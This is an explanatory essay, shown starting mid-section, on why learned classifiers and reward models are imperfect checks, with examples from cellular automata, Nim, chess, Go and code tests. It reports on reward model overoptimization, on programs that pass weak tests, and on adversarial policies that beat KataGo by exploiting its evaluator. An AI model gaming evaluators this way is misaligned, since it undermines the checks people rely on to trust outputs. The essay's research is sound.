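row 0   ... ### ### ### ...     .###.
row 1   ..# .## ### ##. #..
row 2   .#. ..# ### #.. .#.
row 3   #.# .#. ### .#. #.#     ..#..
```

Working backwards shows why this never fails. Under Rule 146, three adjacent black cells can come only from five black cells in the row above. Those five can come only from seven, and the seven only from nine, which make up three black blocks. The cells outside the solid run behave in a complicated way, and changing one can alter the pattern over an ever wider area. But if the change leaves the starting summary the same, it never affects which blocks turn black later. This is an exact counterpart of Jang's stone, which changes the later board but not the winner.

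Rule 128 also has an obvious shortcut, since a black run loses a cell at each end with every step. To predict whether a given block will be black after 3,000 steps of Rule 146, one only has to check whether the 6,003 cells centred on it are all black at the start. On a random starting row, they almost never are, so a classifier that always answered "no" would get a nearly perfect score on this question without providing any useful information.

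Israeli and Goldenfeld coarse-grained 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154, along with their mirror images and colour-reversed versions. In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006), they wrote that they did not know why these rules were exceptions, but suspected a shortage of computing power rather than something deep about the rules.

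The figure of 240 overstates how much became predictable, because a coarse version can be almost as complicated as the original. With blocks of 12 cells, Israeli and Goldenfeld could drop 1,131 of Rule 110's 4,096 block patterns without affecting its long-run behaviour. The coarse version takes somewhat less work to run, but it still has to be run step by step.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found a fully predictable summary of Rule 110, which they call trivial. It records only whether a block shows the pattern white, black, white, black, white. This pattern can appear in the starting row, but the rule never produces it, so the answer after the first step is always "no". *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) reports that Rule 110 became "a much simpler predictable system", but this is true only for questions like whether a block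 shows that pattern.

Rule 110 was also the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld regarded as proven irreducible, because it can carry out any computation. Rule 146 looks irreducible, but nobody had proved it. For a better example, they used an automaton from outside the 256, designed by Albert and Culik, which has 14 colours and can imitate every other cellular automaton. Its designers left part of the rule undefined. Israeli and Goldenfeld completed it so that cells keep their colour in the undefined cases, and found a four-colour summary in which nothing ever changes. The summary shows where three kinds of lasting structure are and leaves out everything that happens between them.

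These results refute the claim that irreducible processes are entirely unpredictable. They give less support to the idea that networks can replace checks, because Israeli and Goldenfeld could search thousands of summaries for one that worked. A developer who has to verify an output can't choose which question to answer. For example, a reliable summary of a program's general quality doesn't establish whether the program ever deletes the wrong file.

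### Nim, where every match counts

Which player can force a win in Nim depends on the size of every heap. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one heap, and whoever takes the last match wins. Suppose the heaps hold 3, 4 and 5 matches, or 011, 100 and 101 in binary. The fours column contains two ones, the twos column contains one, and the ones column contains two. Because one count is odd, the player to move can win. Of the twelve possible moves, only reducing the heap of 3 to 1 wins. The heaps are then 001, 100 and 101, and the opponent is in a losing position because every count is even.

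The opponent now has ten possible moves, and all of them give the other player a winning position. Each move changes one heap's binary number in at least one column while the other heaps stay the same, so at least one column's count of 1s becomes odd. The same is true of every lost position in Nim, so changing any one heap turns a lost position into a winning one. In Go, by contrast, a player can be so far behind that one more stone makes no difference.

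Seeing part of the position doesn't help either. Suppose no heap holds more than one match. The player to move wins if the number of matches left is odd, so the outcome depends only on parity, which is whether that number is odd or even. If someone covers one place that may or may not hold a match, the rest of the table gives no hint about who is winning. Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, contrast this with chess and Go, where most of the board usually gives a fair idea of the whole. Networks learn largely by finding partial clues and improving on them, but parity provides no partial clues to find.

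Zhou and Riis trained an AlphaZero-style program on Nim, with starting heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 matches, and then added heaps of 11 and 13. The program ran 50 to 100 search simulations per move. An exact formula determines which player can win any Nim position, so they could check the network against it instead of relying on a stronger player. The table shows how often the value network predicted the right winner. The share of positions that the player to move can win comes from applying the formula to every position.

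| Heaps | Possible positions | Won for the player to move | Value network correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90.0% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 92.5% | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 93.6% | about 50% |

Lost positions are rare, so an evaluator that called every position a win would have matched the five-heap network's 90%. On a representative sample, it would also have easily beaten the other two networks. The 90% therefore doesn't show that the program had learned Nim, even with five heaps. The scores near 50% probably reflect the training data, in which each game labels one player's positions as wins and the other's as losses. A network that can't tell these positions apart will output values near zero, with more or less arbitrary signs.

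The policy network provides better evidence. It picked a winning move much more often than chance with five heaps, but hardly more often than chance with seven. The seven-heap program's rating against its own earlier versions also stopped rising after about 420 rounds of training.

Irreducibility can't be the reason, because the formula needs only one pass through the heaps. The correct verdicts for all 645,120 positions would fit in about 80 kilobytes. Nor does the network need many layers. For three inputs that are each 0 or 1, parity is

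(at least one is 1) − (at least two are 1) + (all three are 1)

where each bracket counts as 1 if true and 0 if false. With two inputs on, for example, this gives 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. A network with one layer of simple counting units can calculate this, and longer inputs need more units but no more layers. Researchers have built networks that compute parity perfectly with weights set by hand. The function exists and is compact, so what failed was the training.

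Wrong labels are part of the problem. Early in training both sides play badly, and when a player loses from a winning position, that position gets the label "lost". In earlier work, Zhou and Riis found that a modest share of wrong labels is enough to reduce parity learning to guesswork on inputs of moderate length. But they argue that noise is not the whole explanation, because networks struggle with parity even when the labels are right. They note that PonderNet, a network that varies how much computation it uses on each input, reached nearly perfect accuracy on parity, but they expect the computation needed to become enormous as inputs get more complex.

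None of this matters in practice for Nim, because anyone who wants a verdict can apply the formula. It would be a serious problem for a developer if a verdict had a similar rule that nobody had discovered. Training would fail just as it would if no rule existed, so the developer couldn't tell the two cases apart. Wolfram's experiments with networks and cellular automata had the same ambiguity.

Zhou and Riis also distinguish a champion, who wins from the usual starting position, from an expert, who finds the best move in every position that could arise. One of their examples has a heap of two matches and many heaps of one. If there are 100 heaps of one, the first player wins by removing the heap of two. Every later move takes a single match, so the winner can't go wrong. A program could become champion by memorising that opening move and still be unable to say who is winning when 57 or 58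 matches are left. Players can often steer a game towards positions they understand, but a classifier that certifies outputs has to judge whatever it receives. It therefore needs to be an expert, and a high rating from playing games shows only that a program is something like a champion.

### Exact details in chess

Broad features such as material and king safety are useful guides in much of chess, but some endings are close to Nim. Suppose White has a king on e5 and a pawn on e4, Black has only a king on e7, and it is White's turn. The game is a draw with correct play. If the pawn is on e3 instead, White wins by moving it to e4, which uses up a turn and forces the black king to give way. Shannon's point count gives both positions the same score, and a player who judged by how far the pawn had advanced would prefer the drawn one.

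Endgame tables settle such cases. A program starts from every checkmate with a given set of pieces and works backwards. It marks a position as won if some move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent, and as lost if every move leads to one that is won for the opponent. It repeats this until it can mark no more positions, and the rest are draws. The process involves no judgement, so the results are ground truth, and a developer can use them to test any evaluator on positions with up to seven pieces. The developer can also test a network with and without search, with more certainty than games against humans or rival engines would allow.

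Zhou and Riis say that Leela generally has trouble with positions decided by spare moves, including those where a player would prefer not to move. To illustrate this, they built a chess position whose pawns imitate a version of Nim with heaps of three and two. Leela's policy network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50.4% and the winning move 20.7%. Its value network ranked the two moves correctly, estimating a 90.3% chance of winning after the winning move and 18.4% after the losing one, and the search switched to the winning move within a few steps.

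Search didn't always correct the network's mistakes. In a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12, White could force checkmate in five moves. Leela's policy network rated a different move higher, and Leela's search hadn't found the mate after examining more than a million positions. Zhou and Riis expect that a conventional chess search, which goes through the replies systematically, would find it almost at once. A mate in five depends on exact details, and a search guided by a network's ratings can miss the moves that force it.

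Systematic search can also fail. In the fortress game described by Monroe and Chalmers, which ended in a draw, Stockfish scored the position at +7 after searching 11 billion positions, and even +3 corresponds to a winning chance of over 99%. The network that rated a draw as most likely also gave 92.8% of its move probability to what Monroe and Chalmers identify as the only drawing move.

A fortress is a broad feature in Jang's sense, because the attacker can move the pieces in many ways but none of them breaks through. A search that stops before the end of the game finds the attacker well ahead in material in nearly every line, so searching more lines only repeats the same mistake. The network seems to have learned what such a defence looks like. A drawn game doesn't prove that the position was a true draw, since Stockfish may have missed a win, so the example is stronger evidence against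 Stockfish's confidence than for the network's evaluation.

Monroe and Chalmers give another example of the network responding to a small detail. In a different game against Stockfish, Leela advanced a pawn to trap a white rook. The network gave this move a probability of 37%, its highest for any move. When the researchers removed the white pawn on b2, which made the trap impossible, the probability fell to 4.76%. The pawn matters for a reason that recurs in many games, whereas in Nim a single match affects who wins only in combination with all the others.

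### Estimating averages from a network's structure

A developer can sometimes ask how often a network produces unacceptable outputs, rather than whether one particular output is acceptable. The obvious method is to sample inputs at random and check the results, but this is slow when failures are rare. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about three million checks with no failures.

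The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of making AI systems safe, hopes to estimate rare failure rates more efficiently than sampling does by using the network's internal structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. Suppose a failure happens only when three conditions hold together, and analysis of the network shows that they are independent. If each condition holds for one input in a million, all three hold for one in 10^18. Estimating that rate by sampling failures directly would take about 10^18 samples, but estimating the three rates separately takes about three million.

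An estimate that treats two events as independent can be wrong if they are not. Suppose a circuit has three inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, and outputs 1 if the first two are both 1 and the last two are both 1. Each pair is 1 a quarter of the time, so treating the pairs as independent gives an average output of 1/16. The correct average is 1/8, because the pairs share the middle input. An explanation of the circuit's structure would include the shared input, and we could then correct the estimate without running the circuit.

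ARC conjectures that something like this is always possible and calls the conjecture the matching sampling principle. If a network's output has variance V over random inputs, estimating its mean by averaging n samples gives an expected squared error of V/n. Roughly, the principle is that every network has an explanation of its structure, about as long as its list of weights or shorter, that makes it possible to estimate the mean at least as accurately in about the time it takes to run the network n times.

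Without a further condition, an explanation could consist of just the average. To prevent this, ARC splits each input into a context and a remainder. Given a random context, the estimator has to predict the average over remainders, with a small error on average across contexts. A short explanation can't list the answer for every context, so it has to contain information about how the network works.

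The estimate must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it follows from the network's structure and doesn't assume that a sample is representative. Suppose there is reason to expect a network to output 0, but it outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested. A sampler would estimate the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator with no explanation for the pattern may revise its estimate only for those 100 inputs, which are a tiny fraction of the total, so its average would stay near 0. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet prove or refute the principle.

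The principle is limited to matching sampling because some of a network's behaviour may have no explanation. If the average depends on 1,024 cases with effectively random results, and there is time to run 512 of them, knowing the structure gives only a small advantage. ARC expects much larger gains for trained networks, which have more structure to explain. In a version meant for practical use, a second program would build the explanation while the network trains, in about the same amount of time, which would be another form of amortisation.

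In 2025, ARC reported a method that competes with sampling for some random geometric problems, and believed it had one for networks with random weights. It had made partial progress on two-layer networks in which only one layer is trained. It had not yet published these results, and the networks developers use are trained in every layer, so the conjecture rested mostly on intuition. The main argument for it is that if an average differs from what a simple calculation predicts by more than chance would allow, something in the structure must account for the difference.

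Even if the principle is true, it won't replace a check on a single output. In the hashing example, the average is easy to estimate because about half of all starting texts should lead to a final string whose first bit is 1. But someone still has to run the million rounds to find that bit for a particular text.

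## What happens when outputs are selected for a high score

Developers usually test a classifier on ordinary outputs, such as a random sample of a model's answers. They then often use it to pick one answer from many, and the answers it picks are not a random sample. A classifier that makes few mistakes on the sample can still be wrong about most of what it picks. This is one reason some people would use a classifier only to guide a search.

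### The share of accepted outputs that are correct

Let p be the generator's success rate, meaning the share of its outputs that are correct. Let a be the true accept rate, the share of correct outputs that the classifier accepts, and b the false accept rate, the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Of all outputs, a share pa are correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)b are wrong and accepted. The share of accepted outputs that are correct is therefore

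pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

A classifier with a = 0.95 and b = 0.02 accepts 95% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones. If the generator is right half the time, 1,000 outputs include 500 correct ones, of which the classifier accepts 475, and 500 wrong ones, of which it accepts 10. About 98% of the accepted outputs are correct. If the generator is right only 1% of the time, the same classifier accepts on average 9.5 of the 10 correct outputs and 19.8 of the 990 wrong ones, so only about 32% of the accepted outputs are correct.

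To get back to 98% with the weaker generator, b would have to fall to about 0.02%, or one false accept per 5,000 wrong outputs. A developer who tested the classifier on 1,000 wrong outputs and found no false accepts still wouldn't know whether b was that low.

Generating more outputs doesn't solve the problem. If the developer keeps sampling until the classifier accepts something, each new output has the same p, a and b, so the first accepted output has a 32% chance of being correct whether it came on the third attempt or the three-hundredth. Extra attempts only make it more likely that the classifier accepts something. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer within n attempts as the accepted share multiplied by

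1 − (1 − s)^n

where s = pa + (1 − p)b is the chance that the classifier accepts a single output. For the weaker generator, this gives about 8% after 10 attempts and 31% after 100, and it never exceeds 32%. With an exact checker, the developer would have a correct answer 63% of the time after 100 attempts and almost always after 1,000. Still, 32% is a large improvement on 1%, which is why developers use imperfect classifiers this way.

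### Programs that pass weak tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) measured this ceiling for code. It used the original tests from two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the imperfect checker, and much larger test suites for the same tasks as ground truth. One program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

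The researchers generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval task with each model. Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. For several of the weaker models, a passing program was less likely to be correct than the first attempt of GPT-4o, a stronger model, so generating more programs could not close the gap.

Iyengar used the same data to measure b, the share of wrong programs that pass. It rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The tests catch a smaller share of a strong model's mistakes, but a strong model makes fewer of them. Suppose the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, and the tests accept every correct program. With those values of b, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 3% of the strong model's. Because b depends on the generator as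 well as the checker, a developer who switches to a better generator has to measure it again.

Tasks also differ in difficulty, so answers accepted on later attempts are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a developer has 500 easy tasks with p = 0.5 and 500 hard ones with p = 0.01, and uses the classifier from the first example. About 6% of the answers accepted on the first attempt are wrong. By the tenth attempt, the developer has finished nearly all the easy tasks, and about 64% of the answers accepted on that attempt are wrong. Stroebl and colleagues found that the error rate also rose with the number of attempts on HumanEval, though much more steeply for some models than for others. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a paper on training models for mathematics, reports that human experts found more errors in accepted answers when the model had needed more attempts, and that language models acting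 as judges underestimated the errors. A developer who collects training data this way therefore gets the least reliable labels on the hardest problems.

If wrong answers do harm, stopping early can be better even when computation is free. Stroebl and colleagues assigned a value of 1 to each correct program, a penalty to each wrong program that passed, and 0 to giving no answer. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. The result is similar for the mixture of easy and hard tasks above. With the same penalty, accepting an answer is worthwhile only if it has at least an 80% chance of being correct. Answers accepted on the fourth attempt fall short of that, so the developer should stop after three.

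### Best-of-n with a graded score

A graded score may offer a way past the 32% ceiling. In best-of-n, the developer generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. As n grows, the winning score tends to rise, which has much the same effect as raising the threshold. The method therefore depends on how reliable the evaluator is at the very top of its scale.

Suppose two evaluators both accept 95% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones, and give some of the outputs they accept a top score. Both give the top score to 0.1% of wrong outputs, but evaluator A gives it to 20% of correct outputs and evaluator B to only 1%. The table shows the chance of ending up with a correct output when p is 1% and the developer breaks ties at random.

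| Outputs generated | Exact checker | Accept or reject only | Best-of-n, evaluator A | Best-of-n, evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.3% | 8.5% | 8.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 30.8% | 37.0% | 29.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 32.4% | 65.0% | 17.3% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 32.4% | 66.9% | 9.2% |

With 10 outputs, the two evaluators perform almost equally well. With 1,000, A is nearly four times as accurate as B, and B is less accurate than it was with 100. B gets worse because outputs with its top score are less likely to be correct than those with its second-highest score, and when n is large, some output will get the top score.

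Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that, for a single question, the accuracy of best-of-n depends only on p and the evaluator's ROC curve, which plots a against b as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. As n grows, the accuracy approaches the value given by the accepted-share formula with a/b replaced by the slope of the curve at its strict end. In the example, that slope is 200 for A and 10 for B. If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, the accuracy approaches 100%.

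They also showed that, when every output is simply right or wrong, generating more outputs can reduce accuracy only if the curve bends the wrong way somewhere, as B's does. Without such a bend, accuracy levels off. Sampling until an output clears a high threshold is then at least as accurate as best-of-n for the same average number of outputs, and both methods approach the same limit.

Results with small n are weak evidence about results with large n, because they depend on different parts of the curve. Dorner and colleagues proved that, however many small values of n a developer tests, there are evaluators with nearly identical results at those values whose accuracy later diverges, approaching 0% for some and 100% for others. On one school mathematics question, several language models acting as evaluators performed almost identically up to n = 3 and then diverged. Across a full set of such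 questions, a model with 4 billion parameters matched one with 32 billion with few samples per question but fell behind with more. These evaluators wrote out their reasoning before giving a score, so they weren't one-pass classifiers, but the theory applies to any score.

Forecasts can still succeed despite the theorem. Iyengar used a few attempts by software-repair agents to predict the results of up to 16. For picking the highest-scoring attempt, a simple power law was off by 1.6 points on average, compared with 3.3 for Iyengar's own method. For accepting any attempt that scored above a threshold, Iyengar's method was more accurate, off by 2.7 points compared with 6.7 for the power law. However, the damage in the table above begins well beyond 16 attempts.

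The quality of the generator also matters. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) shows that how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible result depends on both the evaluator's ROC curve and how well the generator covers good answers. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* reports that when an evaluator scores unfinished outputs to guide each step, its seemingly harmless errors can grow into severe failures as generation continues.

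Training can have the same accuracy limit as sampling. Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to reward a model whenever the classifier accepts its output, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Dorner and colleagues proved that as the penalty approaches zero, the ideal trained model comes to produce outputs in the same proportions as sampling from the original model until the classifier accepts one. In the first example, the classifier would accept everything the trained model wrote, and 32% of it would be correct.

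### Measured reward and true reward

Researchers had seen too much selection reduce accuracy before they had this theory. In 2021 Karl Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI trained a network to verify solutions to school math problems and used it to pick the best of many candidates. Accuracy rose as the number of candidates grew, but fell beyond a few hundred per problem.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect for answers that vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong. Developers often train a reward model, a network that predicts which answers people will prefer, and then select or train for answers with a high predicted reward. The researchers needed far more judgments than they could practically collect from people, so they treated the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true scores. They used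 90,000 of this model's comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They could then raise a smaller model's score and measure how the larger model's score changed.

They measured selection pressure with the KL divergence, which expresses how far the outputs have moved from those of the original model. For best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms. Writing d for its square root, they found that the true reward follows

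d(α − βd) for best-of-n

d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

where α and β depend on the reward model and the method. The true reward starts at 0, the average for the original model. For best-of-n, it peaks at d = α/2β and then falls.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the true reward is 0.83 at n = 10, peaks at 1.00 near n = 147 and drops to 0.66 at n = 60,000. The decline is slow because d grows very slowly with n. The researchers chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000. It predicted the results well when they tested it up to 60,000.

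Random error can explain part of the gap between measured and true reward. Suppose the measured reward is the true reward plus independent noise, and the true reward and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for a high score then selects equally for quality and for lucky noise, so only half of the measured gain is real. Under these assumptions, the true reward would keep rising, but it fell. Gao and colleagues therefore concluded that there must also be another cause, such as selection finding unusual answers that the reward model badly overrates.

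Larger reward models and more comparisons both led to higher true rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Making the generator larger hardly changed the gap between measured and true reward.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted these methods, so removing the reward model didn't prevent overoptimization. But a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm in the formula may not mean much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found an explicit law for the effect of adding preference data, which a developer would need to decide how many labels to buy.

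### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

A Go program's evaluator can fail in a similar way. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaGo Zero, KataGo combines a network with tree search. They kept KataGo fixed while the opponents played against it and learned from the results. The opponents could make only legal moves, but they could run KataGo's network to predict its replies.

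The first attacker beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. Training this attacker took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. The researchers then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained a second attacker. This one got KataGo to form a large ring-shaped group of stones and then captured the group. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search. It also won 95.7% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a level at which the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Against the version without the passing rule, it won 72% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move.

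Both attackers lose to human amateurs, so they beat KataGo by finding positions it badly misjudges, not by playing Go well. KataGo's evaluator is excellent on positions that arise between strong players, but that is almost no evidence of how well it judges positions an opponent has learned to create. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won most games when KataGo searched about 2,400 times as much, probably because the same network guides the search and evaluates the positions it reaches.

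Training a generator to score well on a classifier is similar to attacking the classifier, even if the developer doesn't intend it and the classifier only checks ordinary homework answers or routine code. Whether training finds weaknesses an attacker could exploit depends on how long it runs and how easily the generator can reach them. The Go experiments don't show how likely this is for text.

### Retraining on failures

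The obvious remedy is to add the failures to the training data. KataGo's developer began doing this in December 2022, starting a small share of training games from ring-shaped positions. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and retraining KataGo for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, in case the original design caused the failures. The table shows how attackers fared against each defence, but the attackers had different amounts of training, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences.

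| Defence | Attacker | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions (December 2023) | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
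| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained ring attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained ring attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Retraining protected KataGo against attacks included in its training. The December 2023 version never lost to the original attacker, and after nine rounds KataGo lost only a few per cent of games to earlier attackers in the series. But new attackers still beat every defended version, often with much less training than the defence had needed. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games took less than 5% as much computation to train as the program it beat.

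Most of the new attacks varied the ring's shape or the stones inside it. To a human player, these differences are subtle and the defence is much the same. The network apparently learned to handle particular rings without learning the general rule that amateurs pick up easily. The vision transformer also lost to ring attacks, so Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play training, or from deep learning more generally.

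They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually fix the problem. But finding the attacks during the nine rounds took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. In Go, each failure can at least be labelled automatically, because the rules determine who won. A developer who wants to retrain a classifier of legal arguments would have to pay someone to find out which accepted arguments were bad.

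### Combining several evaluators

Combining several evaluators works very well if their mistakes are independent. Suppose three classifiers each accept 95% of correct outputs and 2% of wrong ones, and the developer accepts an output when at least two of them do. This rule would accept 99.3% of correct outputs and only 0.12% of wrong ones. If the generator is right 1% of the time, the share of accepted outputs that are correct would rise from 32% with one classifier to 89% with all three.

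Real evaluators often make the same mistakes as one another. Iyengar used verdicts from eight language-model judges, calling one at random each time, and compared a single call with a majority of nine. On MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the eight judges. A majority vote makes such shared mistakes more likely. Using nine calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers by 5% and of correct ones by only 3%. The share of problems solved changed by just −0.3 to +0.1 points.

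Voting did help on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. It cut the false accept rate (the share of wrong answers accepted) by a quarter and raised the true accept rate (the share of correct answers accepted) by 7%. Accuracy rose by 1.2 percentage points with four candidate answers per question and by 4.8 points with 64. Iyengar proved that, for a given task with many candidates, more calls help exactly when they increase the true accept rate by a larger factor than the false accept rate.

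The same data include scores from Weaver, which combines many weak verifiers into one score. The answer with the highest Weaver score was correct 86–93% of the time on MATH-500, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA it was correct about 43% of the time, below the 46–49% for a single judge call.

### Fresh labels and limits on selection

Checking outputs that an evaluator has selected is the most efficient way to learn how it behaves under selection. Checking 100 of them is enough to estimate, to within about 10 percentage points, what share are correct. Random audits of ordinary outputs are much less informative, because the evaluator would have selected very few of those outputs.

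Resetting a classifier's threshold with new labels can also fix some mistakes without retraining. Iyengar compared the wrong answers of two generators, one with 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion, using 19 reward models. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar reset each threshold so that 90% of each generator's correct answers passed, only 9 did, which is about what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had scored higher overall. This fix doesn't work for tests that only pass or fail a program, because they have no threshold to adjust.

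A small labelled sample can also help a developer decide how strictly to select outputs. In Iyengar's tests on software repairs, a classifier with a fixed threshold of 0.5 reduced the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1% when the agent made only one attempt, because it rejected correct repairs and there were no other attempts to use instead. A method that used labelled examples to choose the threshold turned the classifier off for a single attempt, used a lenient threshold for two attempts and a stricter one for four or more. On new tasks, this method came within 0.33 points of the best choice in hindsight, compared with 2.62 points for the fixed threshold.

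In reinforcement learning, developers often limit selection with a penalty for moving away from the original model. Gao and colleagues found that the true reward at a given distance from the original model was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty worked no better than stopping training early. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings. Stopping early requires knowing when the true reward has peaked. They could see the peak because their true reward was a network they could run as often as they liked. A developer who relies on human judgement has to keep paying for new labels during training to find it.

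## How board games differ from open-ended text

Go programs can train without human labels because the rules determine who won every finished game. This is one reason to doubt that success in Go is good evidence about checking legal arguments or news reports. People who say text is different may be referring to any of four features of Go. The board has a fixed size, the rules settle every game, the position contains everything that affects the result, and programs can produce relevant positions by playing themselves. Some kinds of text lack only one of these features, and the consequences for a classifier depend on which one.

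### A board that never grows

In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no efficient algorithm can play perfect chess on boards of every size. They extended chess to n-by-n boards, with more pieces on larger boards, and showed that the time needed to determine who can force a win grows exponentially. J. M. Robson proved a similar result for Go in 1983, under one common version of the rule against repeating positions. Neither result depends on whether P and NP differ. These generalised games are among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time, and the time hierarchy theorem guarantees that some problems in that class are outside P.

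The theorems don't apply directly to the boards people use. A 19×19 Go board has about 2 × 10^170 legal positions. A table with the right verdict for each one would be too large to build, but it would be finite, and complexity theory treats any finite problem as solvable in constant time. So the theorems leave open whether a compact network could judge 19×19 Go perfectly.

Text, like a Go board, has a size limit if a model can read only a million tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible inputs of that length is finite, about 10^5,000,000. In practice, developers train a Go network on the same size of board that it will later judge, while a classifier trained on ten-step arguments may have to judge one with a hundred steps. The limits on fixed-depth networks matter more when a classifier has to judge longer arguments than it was trained on.

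A short text can require a very long check. A claim about a million rounds of hashing fits in one sentence, whereas a game of Go normally ends within a few hundred moves. Developers can restore some of the advantages of a fixed board by refusing long inputs or asking for arguments in short pieces, but someone still has to check that the pieces fit together.

### Where the labels come from

Even in Go, programs could label game outcomes automatically only after people chose suitable rules. In his Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang explains that human players usually stop when both think the game is over, then agree on which stones are dead. If they disagree, they keep playing. Computer programs use the Tromp-Taylor rules, which need no agreement. Each player gets a point for every stone on the board and for every empty point that connects only to that player's stones. A doomed stone counts as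 alive until the opponent captures it, so programs have to play on long after people would have stopped, but a few lines of code can score any final position.

Two people who disagree about a legal argument can't settle it by playing on under fixed rules, as they could with a board game position. They can look for more evidence or ask a third person, but that person may also be wrong. Developers therefore use substitutes for ground truth. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) surveys ten popular benchmarks. One runs unit tests on software repairs, another uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, and four compare answers with a stored key. The remaining four use language models for grading, so a confident wrong answer sometimes passes.

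Nine of the ten benchmarks mark answers as either right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". A classifier trained on those marks would learn to score an honest "I don't know" as low as a false statement. This problem doesn't arise in Go, where players can't abstain from a result.

Each label for text also tends to cover more decisions. Jang imagines two equally strong Go programs playing 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 games because it happened to find one better move. If the developer trains it to imitate the winner's moves, only one of about 30,000 moves teaches it anything new. AlphaGo's tree search avoids this problem by suggesting a better move at every position. Language models that learn from a grade on the whole answer don't get this step-by-step guidance, because the grade doesn't show which sentence made the answer right.

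A commenter on *Planning in LLMs*, a forum post comparing AlphaGo with language models, argues that the difference is whether computation produces new data. Everything relevant to Go is in the game tree, so a program that explores more of the tree is also collecting more data. When a language model thinks for longer and then learns to give the same answer immediately, this amortisation saves computation but adds no new ground truth about the world.

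The commenter expects that a model trained from scratch only on another model's verdicts would learn to write gibberish that the judge overrates. No experiment supports this prediction, but it is consistent with what Gao and colleagues found when they selected answers too strongly with a small reward model. The commenter suggests instead having a model build a large tree of arguments, then asking a person about the uncertain premise that would most change the conclusion. Suppose a case for building a bridge rests on 40 premises, and only the firmness of the riverbed is both uncertain and decisive. One survey of the riverbed would then settle much more than one randomly chosen label.

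### Why tree search fits Go better

AlphaGo's selection rule depends on visiting the same move many times. If a program runs 1,600 simulations across five plausible moves, each move gets 320 visits on average. A bad first estimate soon loses its influence, and the program can use the visit counts to identify moves it has explored too little.

If each "move" is a thought of 20 words, with ten reasonable choices for each word, there are 10^20 possible thoughts, so 1,600 samples will almost certainly all be different. Each thought gets one visit, so its average value is a single estimate from the evaluator. The search becomes best-of-n, with no averaging to reduce the effect of the evaluator's mistakes. Jang gives this as a reason why the rule suits Go but probably not language, where a model is unlikely ever to sample the same continuation twice.

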